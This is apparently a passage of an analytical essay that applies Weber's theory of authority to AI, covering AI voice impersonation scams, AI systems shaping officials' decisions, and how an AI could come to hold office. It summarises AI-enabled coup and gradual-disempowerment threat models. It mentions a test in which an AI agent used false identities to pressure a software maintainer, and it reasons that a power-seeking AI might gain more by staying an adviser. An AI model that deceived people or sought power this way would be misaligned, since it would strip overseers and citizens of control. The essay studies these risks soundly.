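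In June 2025 someone used an imitation of the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, to try to reach three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable described in TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*, the aim was probably to get information or access to accounts. One official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", according to Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*.

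Even a perfect imitation would have given the impostor little authority over these five people. A secretary of state can give orders to American diplomats, but not to another country's ministers, a governor or a member of Congress. The five might have done the supposed Rubio a favour, out of courtesy or to win his goodwill. An American ambassador who received the same message could have taken it as an order. The department warned its own staff in a cable to every embassy and consulate. Lee also mentions an FBI warning from that spring about AI-generated voice messages that impersonated a senior official to try to deceive other officials.

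### Dead leaders in election campaigns

Politicians have openly used AI to borrow the standing of dead leaders. Before Indonesia's February 2024 general election, a senior figure in the Golkar party published a video in which a simulated Suharto asked people to vote for Golkar's candidates. Suharto, who ruled the country for three decades with the party's support, had died in 2008. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a simulation of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister who died in 2018, praised the leadership of his son M. K. Stalin, who had succeeded him as party leader and was then chief minister.

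Both deaths were public knowledge, so few viewers can have thought the man himself was speaking. The simulations also didn't give orders; one asked for votes and the other offered praise. On the definitions used here, this is faked authority only if viewers form some other false belief, such as that the leader had left instructions to this effect.

The videos could still give living politicians an approval that the dead leaders had never expressed. Stalin's descent is genuine and easy to check, but the simulation added what looked like a new endorsement. A charismatic leader can make someone his legitimate successor by naming him, and doing so through a simulation is like adding a clause to a dead man's will. A living leader can disown a simulated endorsement, but Suharto could not object to what Golkar had him say. In practice, any obedience the simulation won would benefit the people who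 wrote its words.

It is hard to say whether the videos won any obedience, because voters had many other reasons to support Golkar or Stalin's party. A devoted follower's reaction to contrary evidence would be more informative than the election results. Suppose someone voted as the simulated Suharto asked, then learned of a genuine letter in which Suharto had turned against the party. If they felt guilty, that would suggest they had voted out of obedience to him.

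Ordinary criminals exploit personal standing too. *Fla. Man Gets 4 Years In Crypto Scam Using Fake AI Voice* (Kim, 2026) reports that a Florida man used AI-generated voice notes to impersonate a famous YouTuber, obtained $260,000 in cryptocurrency, and was sentenced to nearly four years in prison. A person who sends money to a favourite YouTuber may be doing him a favour or expecting a profit, so the payments are not necessarily obedience either. But the fraud depended on a reputation that the real YouTuber had already built.

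### Why a fake seldom becomes a position

Successful impostors have mostly obtained single acts of compliance, such as an arrest or a series of bank transfers, but authority also covers future commands. A real finance chief who gives an order on Monday can expect staff to follow another on Friday, whereas each further order from an impostor gives someone another chance to check who sent it.

An impostor's risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of orders given, whereas a real office-holder gives hundreds of orders a year and passes every check. Suppose each of the impostor's orders has a 5% chance of prompting a check that exposes the fraud, independently of the others. The probability of getting through *n* orders is then 0.95 to the power of *n*, which is 95% for one order, about 46% for 15, and less than 1% for 100.

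Organizations have three main ways of exposing a fake:

- Written records let people compare an order with other documents. A forged parking fine may look perfect, but its number will match nothing in the city's register.
- A hierarchy with divided duties means that deceiving one person may not be enough. In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank allegedly authorized a transfer of about $2.8 million for the fake executives, but the bank's back office stopped it, as IBTimes UK reports.
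- Confirmation with a superior brings in someone who knows whether the order is real. This is how the Arup fraud came to light, although only after the money had gone.

These safeguards work only if people feel free to use them. A private who telephones headquarters to check whether his captain is genuine risks punishment if the captain is. An organization that trains its members to obey without asking is therefore easier to deceive. Secrecy also hinders checks. Prosecutors say that the fake lawyer's script discouraged employees from discussing the deal with colleagues, which would have delayed a check much as Voigt's ban on telephone calls did.

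Safeguards against faked authority are also weakest when the claimed position has no superior. Voigt commanded his soldiers for an afternoon, whereas the false Dmitry ruled for nearly a year, partly because a doubtful subject had nobody above the tsar to ask. A prophet has no superior whom a doubter could ask either, so someone who thinks that a chatbot is passing on divine messages cannot confirm them that way.

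In almost all these cases, people used AI to fake authority. The exception is a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. If the maintainer had given in, he would have been responding to people who did not exist. An agent that succeeds this way gains no standing of its own, and it has a reason to hide what it is from its target.

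Faked authority can become genuine if someone entitled to grant the position grants it. Weber mentions privileges under patrimonial rulers that only formally recognized powers people had already usurped. If a modern city discovered that an AI had been issuing parking fines under an invented warden's name, it would probably shut the system down and refund the drivers. But if the fines had been fair, the council might instead pass a by-law giving the AI the job. Drivers who learned the truth and kept paying would then be obeying an AI that held its position by law.

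## Power without authority: acting through human office-holders

An AI that openly drafts a minister's letters, ranks her cases and keeps her files may determine much of what her department does, even if nobody thinks they have to obey it. Citizens obey the minister, who signs the decisions. In law the AI is only a tool, but the minister may not be deciding much herself.

Weber saw human officials gain power over their superiors in the same way, and his explanations can be tested on software.

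### The official and the minister

Weber thought that, in the long run, a trained permanent official is more likely to get his way than the cabinet minister above him, who is not a specialist. He can do so without disobeying her, because he selects the options she sees, tells her which of them the law allows, and remains in his post when she moves to another department.

Suppose a new transport minister wants lower parking fines for carers who visit patients at home, while her officials prefer a flat fine. They tell her that checking who is a carer would cost €3 million a year, and they offer her three schemes, two of them plainly unworkable. She picks the third, which is close to what they wanted. An AI that estimates the costs, selects the schemes and drafts the regulation could lead her to the same choice.

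It is less clear that the AI would have got its way. Power in Weber's sense is the ability to carry out one's own will, and the AI may have no will. Its paper might favour flat fines only because most of the regulations in its training data impose them. If the preference comes from the supplier's settings, or from the civil servant who wrote the system's instructions, the supplier or the civil servant has the power. An AI has power of its own only if it keeps pushing towards a result when its users try to prevent it. The minister could test this by telling it to make the best case for the carers. If it does so competently, the original preference was weak. If flat fines return in draft after draft, whatever her instructions, the system is behaving like Weber's official.

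In some ways an AI is in a weaker position than the official. A minister can put the same question to a competitor's model within minutes, but she has no second civil service to check an official's advice against. A model may also be obsolete within a year, while an official can outlast several ministers. But models trained on similar texts may share a bias, and a minister might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

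Mökander and Schroeder argue that science can supply the means of policy but not its ends. This suggests that the minister keeps the most important choice, though in practice a briefing paper mixes means and ends. The €3 million figure is an estimate, but whether that is too much to spend on carers is a question about ends. If the draft calls the scheme "unaffordable", she may not notice that she had a choice.

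### Files and official secrets

Weber described bureaucratic administration as control on the basis of knowledge. Technical training gives officials a good deal of power, and their work adds to it, because they learn facts that outsiders do not know and accumulate documents that only they can consult. He attributed the concept of "official secrets", which is typical of bureaucracy, to officials' striving for power.

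An AI that keeps the records could acquire a similar advantage without hiding anything. Suppose it condenses a thousand pages of correspondence into two, and nobody reads the originals. The minister would not know about any letter the summary left out. A clerk who buries a letter does so deliberately, but the AI may omit one simply because it classed the letter as irrelevant.

However, any other model with permission to read the archive can search it too. A parliamentary committee could run its own system over the same files and compare the results. Human officials could protect their secrets partly because no committee had time to read all their files. AI could therefore break the officials' monopoly on the files if the law gives outsiders access.

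Knowledge of the system itself is harder to share, because much of it belongs to the supplier. Weber compared official secrets with the commercial secrets of a business, and a department that uses a supplier's AI system has to deal with both. He also thought that only capitalist entrepreneurs had stayed relatively immune to control by bureaucratic knowledge. An AI supplier is such an entrepreneur, and the department uses its product in its own work.

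This appears to be common in the US federal government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI projects whose origin was disclosed by agencies. The government has few specialists of its own to question the contractors. Of the more than 56,000 technical jobs it has advertised since 2016, just under 3% explicitly mentioned AI, and since the start of 2025 it has advertised only 160 full-time posts that required AI expertise.

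### Machinery for whoever controls it

Weber wrote that the bureaucratic machinery normally keeps running even after a violent revolution or an enemy occupation, just as it did for the previous legal government. Modern society cannot do without it, and people who try to escape it have to build their own organization, which also becomes bureaucratic. For Weber, the question was therefore always who controls the existing machinery.

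Software fits this description even better than officials do. The German officials of 1918 needed reasons to keep working, but a program runs for whoever has the passwords. In an occupied town, human clerks can lose files, work slowly or warn the people on a list. An AI doing their work could give the occupiers the complete list the same evening, unless its builders had designed it to refuse.

But an AI can also stop working more abruptly than a bureaucracy. Clerks can carry on after an invader cuts off communication with the capital, whereas a town hall loses access to a model in a supplier's data centre once the supplier closes its account. An invader who captures a ministry might therefore not gain control of the AI it used, unless the ministry runs its own copy on site.

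### When a signature is a decision

Ministers have long signed letters that other people wrote. The signature was often a formality, but a human official had usually considered the matter, and the minister could question or discipline that official. If only an AI has considered the matter, the signature may be the only thing that connects the decision to a responsible person.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and carry out policy, while the legal standards for delegation, giving reasons and judicial review still assume human officials. If a court asks why a minister refused a permit, it will receive reasons in her name, but an AI may have written them as well as the refusal. The paper concludes that the law should treat some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, the state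 and businesses. That seems premature where the main problem is that officials sign without checking carefully, since giving them more time is easier than adding a new kind of actor to the law.

A signature is a formality if the signer would have signed whatever the system put in front of her. To make a real decision, one in which her own view of the case can change the result, she has to know enough to judge the case, have time to do so, and be able to refuse without endangering her job. Nobody can tell from one signature whether she made a real decision, but a large number of signatures provide evidence.

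| What to observe | Sign of a real decision | Sign of a formality | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Enough to read the papers, and more for difficult cases | 40 seconds for a file that takes six minutes to read | An officer may leave a file open while she does something else |
| Rate of changes | It rises when the system makes more mistakes | It stays near zero however the system performs | An accurate system leaves little to change, and corrections of style may inflate the rate |
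| Reasons | She can say what convinced her and what would have changed her mind | She can only repeat the system's summary | Someone who remembers the summary well may sound convincing |

How often the officer changes recommendations is the easiest of these to record but the hardest to interpret. A supervisor can make this rate more informative by slipping, say, ten wrong recommendations into a month's work and intercepting any that the officer signs. An officer who normally catches 30% of mistakes would miss all ten only about 3% of the time, so if she misses them all, her signature is probably close to a formality.

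An AI system that chooses which cases an official sees can hold much of the power, even if the official makes a real decision on each of them. America's Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses machine-learning models to help decide which tax returns to audit first, as FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports. An auditor may spend days on each return and reach her own conclusion, yet never see the returns that the models ranked low, and nobody signs off on leaving those unaudited. If the models overlook some form of tax evasion, careful auditing of the top-ranked returns will not reveal it, and the IRS would have to audit a random sample of the rest. Experiments on automation bias cannot detect this problem when they show participants every case.

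### AI in government work in 2025 and 2026

The US government publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that supervises federal agencies, listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 for 2024 (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). About half of the 2025 uses, 1,818, were in operation or on trial (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

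The growth is probably smaller than it looks. Brookings started from a higher total for 2024 and calculated a rise of 69%, not 105%. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that the rise probably reflected better reporting, new uses and NASA's contribution. NASA alone reported 425 uses, up roughly 2,260%, and that increase accounts for about a fifth of the rise in OMB's figures.

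Drafting with AI has spread quickly. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 11 federal agencies increased their uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Their total AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. GAO listed better "written communications" among the benefits, according to FedScoop's *Generative AI use is ‘escalating rapidly’ in federal agencies, GAO finds* (2025).

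The inventory also leaves out much everyday drafting. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require a separate entry for ordinary commercial AI products unless their use is "high-impact". An official who writes all her letters with an AI assistant built into her word processor may therefore add nothing to the total. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not even have to certify that they used such products.

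Government agencies already use AI in casework, close to decisions about individuals. Brookings counted 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support services and the processing of benefits, and 170 at the Department of Justice that support law enforcement. Agencies classed 445 uses across the government as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is "the principal basis" for an outcome with serious effects. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation, agencies had not given all the required information about how they control the risks.

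That classification depends on whether the official who signs actually makes the decision. Under the Biden administration's wider definition, an AI use qualified if it significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their special status between 2024 and 2025, including systems that sort threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. This may be correct if an agent reads every report and judges it for himself. But if he works down the list and never reaches the bottom, the ranking is the principal basis for deciding which threats nobody investigates. The agency also has an incentive to call its own review genuine, because it then avoids the duty to report on the risks.

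GAO (2026) requires its staff to review AI-generated material before using it and to check that it rests on verifiable sources, so that nobody accepts it "at face value". The rule is sensible, but neither its existence nor the number of AI uses shows how carefully busy people follow it. Finding out how many signatures have become formalities would require agencies to publish the time officials spend on each case and the share of mistakes they catch.

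### A ruler without a human staff

So far the AI has worked beside human officials, but it could also replace them. Weber noted that even a ruler who no longer claims legitimacy towards his subjects still needs some basis for his guards' obedience, and guards who serve only for money may leave for a better offer.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this dependence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

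1. Anyone who seizes power has needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers to occupy the capital and officials to keep the government running.
2. Some of them may refuse, and the prospect of refusal deters many attempts.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials.
4. A leader could make the systems loyal to himself alone, hide such a loyalty in systems that others trust, or keep the most capable systems for his own group.
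5. A few people could then take power without winning over anyone else.

The leader would control software of this kind as he controls a tank. It would not obey in Weber's sense, because it need not believe that he has any right to command. Weber's reason for expecting rulers to cultivate legitimacy would then largely disappear, since neither the subjects nor the staff would have to believe that the ruler is legitimate.

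One reply is that the ruler needs his human staff while he is replacing them. Generals have to order the machines that will make their soldiers unnecessary, and officials have to pay for those machines, so either group could refuse at any point. But they may have no reason to refuse if each purchase looks like an ordinary way to save money and the machines' hidden loyalty becomes visible only once the old staff has gone.

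A more practical reply is that AI systems depend on people to supply electricity and chips and to carry out repairs and updates. FedTech reports that the IRS lost 63 employees who had worked on AI when it cut its staff, and that GAO warned this undermined the agency's ability to build and operate such tools. A ruler who dismissed 100,000 officials could end up depending on a few hundred engineers, any of whom might be able to stop the whole administration. This is a serious obstacle at present, but it would shrink if AI took over most of the maintenance, and a few hundred people are much easier to bribe or watch than an army.

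Anyone who can switch off the AI systems also has power over the ruler who depends on them. A foreign supplier could disable his administration overnight, unless the ruler owned the data centres and had his own copy of the model. But the same supplier could also dictate terms to a lawful government. The off switch protects citizens best when several institutions can use it and none can do so secretly.

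Designers could also build AI systems that can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI systems assisting coups, and audits for secret loyalties. The software would then do what Weber expected of an official, who serves the legal order and owes the person in power nothing beyond what that order requires. But someone who controls the model can retrain it after the audit, so the auditors need continuing access, and the ruler must not be able to dismiss them.

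Finally, the plan is dangerous for the ruler himself. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who seize power through AI have to trust it and cannot easily use humans to control it, so a system with its own aims could take power from them. Weber's Mamelukes, purchased slaves who became the real rulers, are a human precedent. The danger might deter a cautious usurper, but a reckless one would expose everyone else to it.

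### Influence that fades without a seizure

People can lose influence over the state without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Elections are the visible form of control, but states also depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and apply the law, and even a dictatorship needs human guards. All of these people can withhold their cooperation or use their discretion.

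States that live off oil show what may happen when a government depends less on its people. They need less from their taxpayers, so they can listen to them less. Many more governments could be in this position if AI came to produce most of the wealth and do most of the administration. They would have reasons to let this happen. AI may be cheaper and faster than human staff, rival states would be adopting it too, and it would form no power base of its own if the government could control it.

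Weber's minister could replace the officials who used to outmanoeuvre her with an AI that has no ambitions, and expect to be in charge at last. But if she then asks the AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means, she will only "ostensibly" decide, as Kulveit and colleagues put it. This can happen even if the AI wants nothing. Each system can do exactly what its users ask while the government as a whole loses its reasons to care what citizens think.

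Voters could intervene by demanding limits on AI, or the state could tax AI companies and share out the money. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between parts of society can work in either direction, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. Citizens who live on state payments have an income, but the state gains power over them and no longer needs their taxes.

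In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account is technologically deterministic. He argues that it includes the feedback that makes matters worse but not the feedback that would hold them back, and so depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they think is coming. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, civil servants might strike, or voters elect an anti-AI government, long before any system could replace them. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from the technology itself.

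There is some evidence for this resistance. Brookings says low public trust and a cautious official culture are among the things slowing the American government's adoption of AI, and nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known had not got past a trial. But Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss opposition and give reasons why it might fail. He also counts lock-in, the tendency of early choices to become hard to reverse, among the social mechanisms that matter, and lock-in would support their conclusion. His argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflicts. People did win in the Horizon, Robodebt and Dutch benefits scandals, after years of harm, through courts, politicians and journalists who could still reach their own conclusions.

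Human discretion is also not always worth keeping. Mökander and Schroeder cite Sparks and Jayaram, who argue that automation can make citizens freer because they no longer depend on an official's arbitrary will. An applicant whom a prejudiced clerk would have turned away may well prefer the software. This is a good reason to automate some routine decisions, but this freedom does not replace the protection Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, which is the ability of many officials to refuse when a government orders something terrible.

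Norway is one exception to the pattern in oil states. It was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a government's growing independence from its taxpayers. But Norway's government still relies on human officials, police and soldiers, and a fully automated government would not.

In principle, a government could switch the systems off if it disliked the result, but it would need people who could take over the work immediately. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does so. A benefits office might then be able to turn its system off but have no staff who knew how to calculate a pension. The office could test whether its staff could cope by processing claims without the system for one week a year. If pensions were still paid on time, the minister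 could credibly threaten to turn the system off.

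## The argument that office is the path most open to an AI

An AI that works through human officials gets results without anyone believing that it has a right to command. To hold authority openly, it would need people to have that belief. There is a simple argument that it could win this most easily by filling an office:

1. Under legal authority, people owe obedience to rules and offices, not to persons.
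2. The nature of an office-holder therefore matters less than a valid appointment.
3. An AI can do the work that many offices require.
4. Institutions already follow the outputs of computers.
5. Traditional authority requires a past, and charismatic authority requires a person whom followers recognize as exceptional. An AI has neither.

The first premise is Weber's. The others extend his account to machines, and each is open to objections.

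### Rules, appointments and office-holders

Weber qualified his claim that people obey the law and not the person. He thought belief in legality is partly a habit, and that violating this tradition may even destroy the belief. The officials people are used to obeying have all been human, so a by-law that gives a post to software could be valid and still conflict with their idea of what an official is.

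Traffic lights show that people can keep obeying after a machine replaces an official, but not that they would treat the machine as the new office-holder. Drivers who once stopped for a policeman's raised hand now stop for a red light, even when nobody is watching. They probably regard the light as the city's equipment.

Schmitz and Bryson give two reasons why the nature of the office holder matters. One is what Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge call the "public service bargain", in which officials accept limited discretion and a fixed career path in return for job security and a smaller share of the blame. An AI gains nothing from security, so it cannot be a party to this bargain. A city could reply that it only wanted the reliable conduct the bargain produces, and that it can get this by testing and adjusting the software. Drivers also pay parking fines without asking what the warden gets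 out of the job.

Their other reason is harder to answer. Following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that a bureaucracy is stable partly because its officials have different moral outlooks, so some will question an instruction that others would carry out. Suppose a city tells 100 caseworkers to reject valid applications, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If 100 copies of one model do the work and all react the same way, the probability stays at 2%. Real copies would behave somewhat differently because each sees different files, but they would be much more alike than 100 people.

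The premise about appointment is therefore plausible for a single post but misleading for a whole administration. Replacing one caseworker with an AI changes little, but replacing all of them removes a protection against bad orders. Losing that protection is a reason for governments not to replace them all, but it would not stop the public from obeying each AI caseworker.

### Ability and public acceptance

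The premise claims only that an AI can do the work of many offices. Some office work seems too unpredictable for a machine. Schmitz and Bryson cite Michael Lipsky and Herbert Simon, who argued that no set of instructions can cover every case, so officials constantly have to interpret vague laws and reconcile conflicting orders. Language models can at least attempt this kind of interpretation.

The premise also shows only that an AI could fill an office. It gives no one a reason to appoint the AI, because being able to do the work is an equally good reason to use it as a tool. If software judges parking appeals well, the city can have an officer sign the results or rely on a deeming provision, which legally treats the software's decisions as an officer's.

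Most of the evidence that institutions follow computers comes from cases where a human institution had adopted and defended the computer, as the Post Office did with Horizon. Public reaction to AI in government is more mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the United Kingdom who each read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions humans did the work, and in others an AI did it and brought clear benefits. A third group mentioned the same benefits but added a risk that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that its workings were obscure.

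When participants read only about the benefits, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but their sense of losing control over government decisions also rose, by 0.36 points. When they read about a risk as well, trust fell below its level in the human version, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

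Trust and obedience differ, since a woman can feel powerless and still think she owes her taxes. The descriptions also presented the risks as facts, so it is unsurprising that they put people off. But the results suggest that an AI would meet more resistance as a candidate for an office than as a tool that officials use quietly. A proposal to create the office would start a public debate in which opponents would raise these risks.

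*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox" that would help the AI. According to the paper, a decision from a system with a known objective looks more legitimate than the same decision from a human administrator, who may seem subjective. The difference is supposed to be strongest where the subject is too complex for people to check. The experiment seems to contradict this, because trust fell when participants learned that an AI's workings were obscure. Both could be right if people trust an obscure system until someone points out its obscurity. The paradox is still a conjecture about future systems, whereas the experiment measured what people say now.

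### Does an AI lack a past and a personality?

An AI's lack of a past is not permanent. A system that allocates a village's water for three generations could acquire traditional authority, and one that knows all the precedents could become something like an elder. Some chatbot users already treat a persona as an exceptional individual, but so far researchers have mostly documented attachment without clear obedience. The premise is therefore a reasonable description of the present but too strong as a claim about what is possible.

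A more serious problem is that charismatic authority needs no institution's approval, since no council can prevent a believer from deciding that a chatbot speaks with divine authority. An AI office has to be created by an institution, which can refuse, and most existing law does not provide for one. Albania's "minister" Diella, for example, turned out to be legally a tool, not an officeholder. If "most open" means that the fewest institutions have to agree, charisma is more open than office.

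The argument also assumes that Weber's list is complete. Torkestani and Mansouri propose another type, "rational-technical authority", which would be easier for an AI to gain than an office because people would defer to the calculation itself and no one would have to appoint the AI. So far there is little evidence that people feel a duty to obey a calculation that no rule authorizes.

If a rule-making body wants an AI to hold authority, giving it an office would require less change in people's beliefs than traditional or charismatic authority would. Citizens already accept that a council can create posts and decide who fills them, so they would only have to accept that a machine can fill one.

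### Easy to enter, but not the best way to gain power

The features that make an office easy to give to a machine also limit what the machine can do with it, so the path most open to an AI is not necessarily the best way for it to gain power. A council can safely let an AI issue parking fines because the by-law confines it to parking, drivers can appeal, and the council can dismiss the AI. A prophet can ask much more of his followers because they have no such safeguards.

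Weber also thought that bodies outside the hierarchy must restrain a bureaucracy by making its rules, checking whether it follows them, and granting the money it needs. An AI official that tried to extend its powers would therefore need the cooperation of a legislature, an auditor and a treasury, all of which have their own reasons to refuse.

Promotion would not make an AI the head of a bureaucracy. Weber observed that the head of an organization gets the position by election, by a predecessor's choice, or by possessing it as a monarch or business owner does. He concluded that the top of a bureaucracy is never purely bureaucratic. Technical merit might take an AI to the post just below the minister's, but to replace the minister it would need something examinations don't measure, such as a party's support or a popular following.

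One objection is that the top position may not matter much, because trained officials often get their way against ministers. They do so through their knowledge, their files and their choice of what the minister sees. An office gives access to these advantages, but an adviser without one can have them too. A mayor's AI assistant can comment on schools, bridges and police budgets in a single morning, and nobody can appeal against its advice. If the same system became the city's parking adjudicator, it would gain the right to command drivers but might lose its influence over everything else. An AI that sought power, or a company that sought power through an AI, might therefore gain more by remaining an adviser than by taking the office.

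In its discussion of concentrated power, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that influence alone does not establish lasting disempowerment, because a full account has to explain why the available means of correction fail. For an AI official, those means include appeals, audits, control of the budget, repeal of the by-law and dismissal.

Dismissal seems the most likely of these to fail, and it could fail even if the AI did not resist. The council would still have the right to dismiss the AI, but could not use that right if nobody else knew how to do the work. Wuttke and colleagues also draw on research showing that an agent who knows far more than the people who appointed it can become very hard to overrule.

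### The three types compared

The table compares what an AI would need, and what it would get, under each type of authority.

| | Traditional | Charismatic | Rational-legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose belief it needs | Most of the community, who must think the arrangement has always existed | Each follower's | The rule-makers must create the post; officials and the public must accept the rule as valid |
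| Time to acquire | Probably generations, unless it takes over an existing role | Possibly weeks | The time it takes to pass a rule and make an appointment |
| Scope | Whatever custom covers, plus some free discretion | Potentially a follower's whole life, but followers only | The listed matters only, but for everyone under the rules |
| Durability | High while the custom lasts | Low, because the AI must keep proving itself and its owner may retire it | High for the office, lower for any particular holder |
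| Ease of withdrawal | Hard, because nobody has a clear right to abolish a custom | An owner can remove the AI but cannot end the belief | Easy on paper; hard if nobody else can do the work |

Office can seem more powerful than it is because it can reach many people while covering only a narrow range of matters. An AI adjudicator might command a million drivers, but only about parking, while a charismatic chatbot could tell its 50 disciples whom to marry and where to live. Narrow power over many people is usually more useful for moving money or running a service, but the disciples are more useful to someone who needs a few people to take great personal risks.

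Durability is the most disputed entry in the table. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that an AI's legitimacy is fragile because all of it comes from the institutions that use the AI. They treat this legitimacy as an extension of Weber's legal type without the accountability that Weber assumed. After a scandal, a government can hold hearings, apologize and change its leaders, but an AI depends on humans to rebuild trust in it.

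One of their examples is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the exams. British universities use these grades for admission. The algorithm systematically lowered the grades of students from disadvantaged schools, based on those schools' past performance. After a public outcry, the government abandoned it and used teachers' assessments.

The case supports their claim about the algorithm, but the education system kept its right to award grades. Students who had rejected the algorithm's grades accepted new ones from the same system. An office can therefore outlast its holder, and an AI could lose the legitimacy it borrowed from an institution while the institution carried on.

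Replacing the algorithm was also unusually easy, because the teachers were still there and knew their students. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also describe a British system for detecting welfare fraud that flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Criticism forced the government to pause parts of that system, but its underlying logic remained in the administration, according to their paper.

### A grants system in four steps

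An AI's power and its authority can grow at different rates. A hypothetical example is a city that gives €2 million a year to neighbourhood groups such as choirs, sports clubs and food banks, and receives 400 applications.

In the first year, an AI advises a grants officer by scoring each application and writing a half-page summary. The officer reads the applications herself and departs from 60 of the AI's recommendations. When a score changes her mind, the AI has influenced her without exercising authority, because the decision is hers and she has no duty to follow the score. The AI cannot give orders to anyone, and the officer does not even have to open its summary.

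In the second year, to save time, the council decides that each of the AI's recommendations takes effect after ten working days unless the officer objects in writing. She objects to eight. The AI still has no authority of its own, since her silence legally counts as her decision, but it now determines far more of the outcomes. Objecting takes her an hour, and she will get the blame if the objection turns out to be a mistake.

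Weber described a similar pressure on rulers who had formal advisers. A ruler could ignore the advice, but if his policy failed, people might blame him for not having listened. The Roman Senate probably began as an advisory body to the magistrates. It came to dominate them, mainly because it controlled finance and senators and magistrates belonged to the same social class. Its resolutions kept the polite formula "if it pleases them", but in fact they bound the magistrates. The grants AI would similarly gain authority over the officer if she came to think she had no right to object. Until then, it cannot override her objection or pay out any money without her.

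In the third year, the council makes the AI the sole decision-maker. A by-law lets it award grants of up to €10,000 in its own right, with appeals to a panel of three councillors. If people accept the by-law as written, the AI now holds authority, although not in every decision. A choir that it turns down receives no money but has not obeyed anyone. But the city treasurer must pay a chess club that she considers undeserving, and a food bank must send in its receipts by 1 March because the award requires it, so both are obeying the AI. If the by-law had deemed the decisions to be the grants officer's, the treasurer and the food bank would have been obeying the officer.

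The AI still cannot exceed its budget, award more than €10,000, decide appeals or give orders to a group that has not applied. It also loses its post if the council repeals the by-law.

In the fourth year, the AI drafts its own criteria. It finds that groups with two years of audited accounts rarely misuse money, and proposes to fund only those. The council approves the draft after four minutes of discussion, and the share of the money that goes to new groups falls from 30% to zero. The AI still has authority over individual grants, but it shapes the criteria without having the authority to set them, because they are binding only through the council's vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe a larger version of this situation, in which politicians formally make laws that AI systems have written.

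The new criteria also make appeals less useful. The panel can review only whether the AI applied the criteria correctly, so a new group that might have won its appeal in the third year now loses. If the council let the AI enact criteria without a vote, the AI would have the authority to make rules as well as apply them, and the council would give up one of the outside controls Weber considered necessary. Even then, the AI could not order the council to provide next year's €2 million.

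Whether that last limit is real depends on what would happen in a conflict. Weber judged the division of powers in a constitution by asking what would follow if a necessary compromise failed. He thought that an English king who tried to rule without an approved budget would risk his crown, while a Prussian king before the revolution would not. If the council rejected the criteria and stopped paying for the AI, it would win as long as the grants officer could still process 400 applications by hand. If she had retired and nobody else knew how, the groups would go unpaid until the council gave in, and the supplier would have power over the council without any right to command it.

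### Popular leaders and emergencies

An AI could also gain a position through a mixture of types of authority. Suppose a president wins a landslide and names an AI "housing commissioner", with orders to allocate every empty flat in the country. No law defines the post, and owners hand over their keys because they trust the president.

Weber's account of leaders who depend on popular approval suggests why one might want an AI. Such a leader usually tries to build a prompt and efficient administration, because prosperity and victories count as proof of his charisma. But a successful human lieutenant can become a rival, and Weber warned that striking victories are dangerous for republics because they let a general make charismatic claims. An AI might attract admirers too, but the leader could rename it or replace it with another model.

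Such an appointment would give the AI wide but insecure power. Weber noted that at the height of a revolutionary dictatorship, the leader's staff tend to have specific tasks from which he can recall them at any time, as the agents of the Committee of Public Safety did in revolutionary France. The housing commissioner would have a task of this kind rather than an office with a legally defined jurisdiction. It could ignore property law while the president remained popular. But the owners would be obeying him through it, so they would probably stop obeying it if he fell. If it allocated flats badly, he could blame it and dismiss it the same day.

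The AI's position might outlast the leader whose popularity supports it if someone turned it into an office. Weber traced the French system of prefects, the officials who represent the state in each region, to the administration of the revolutionary dictatorship. A later parliament could likewise pass a housing law that kept the AI in place but limited its powers and allowed appeals. The AI would lose much of its power, but its authority would no longer depend on one man's popularity.

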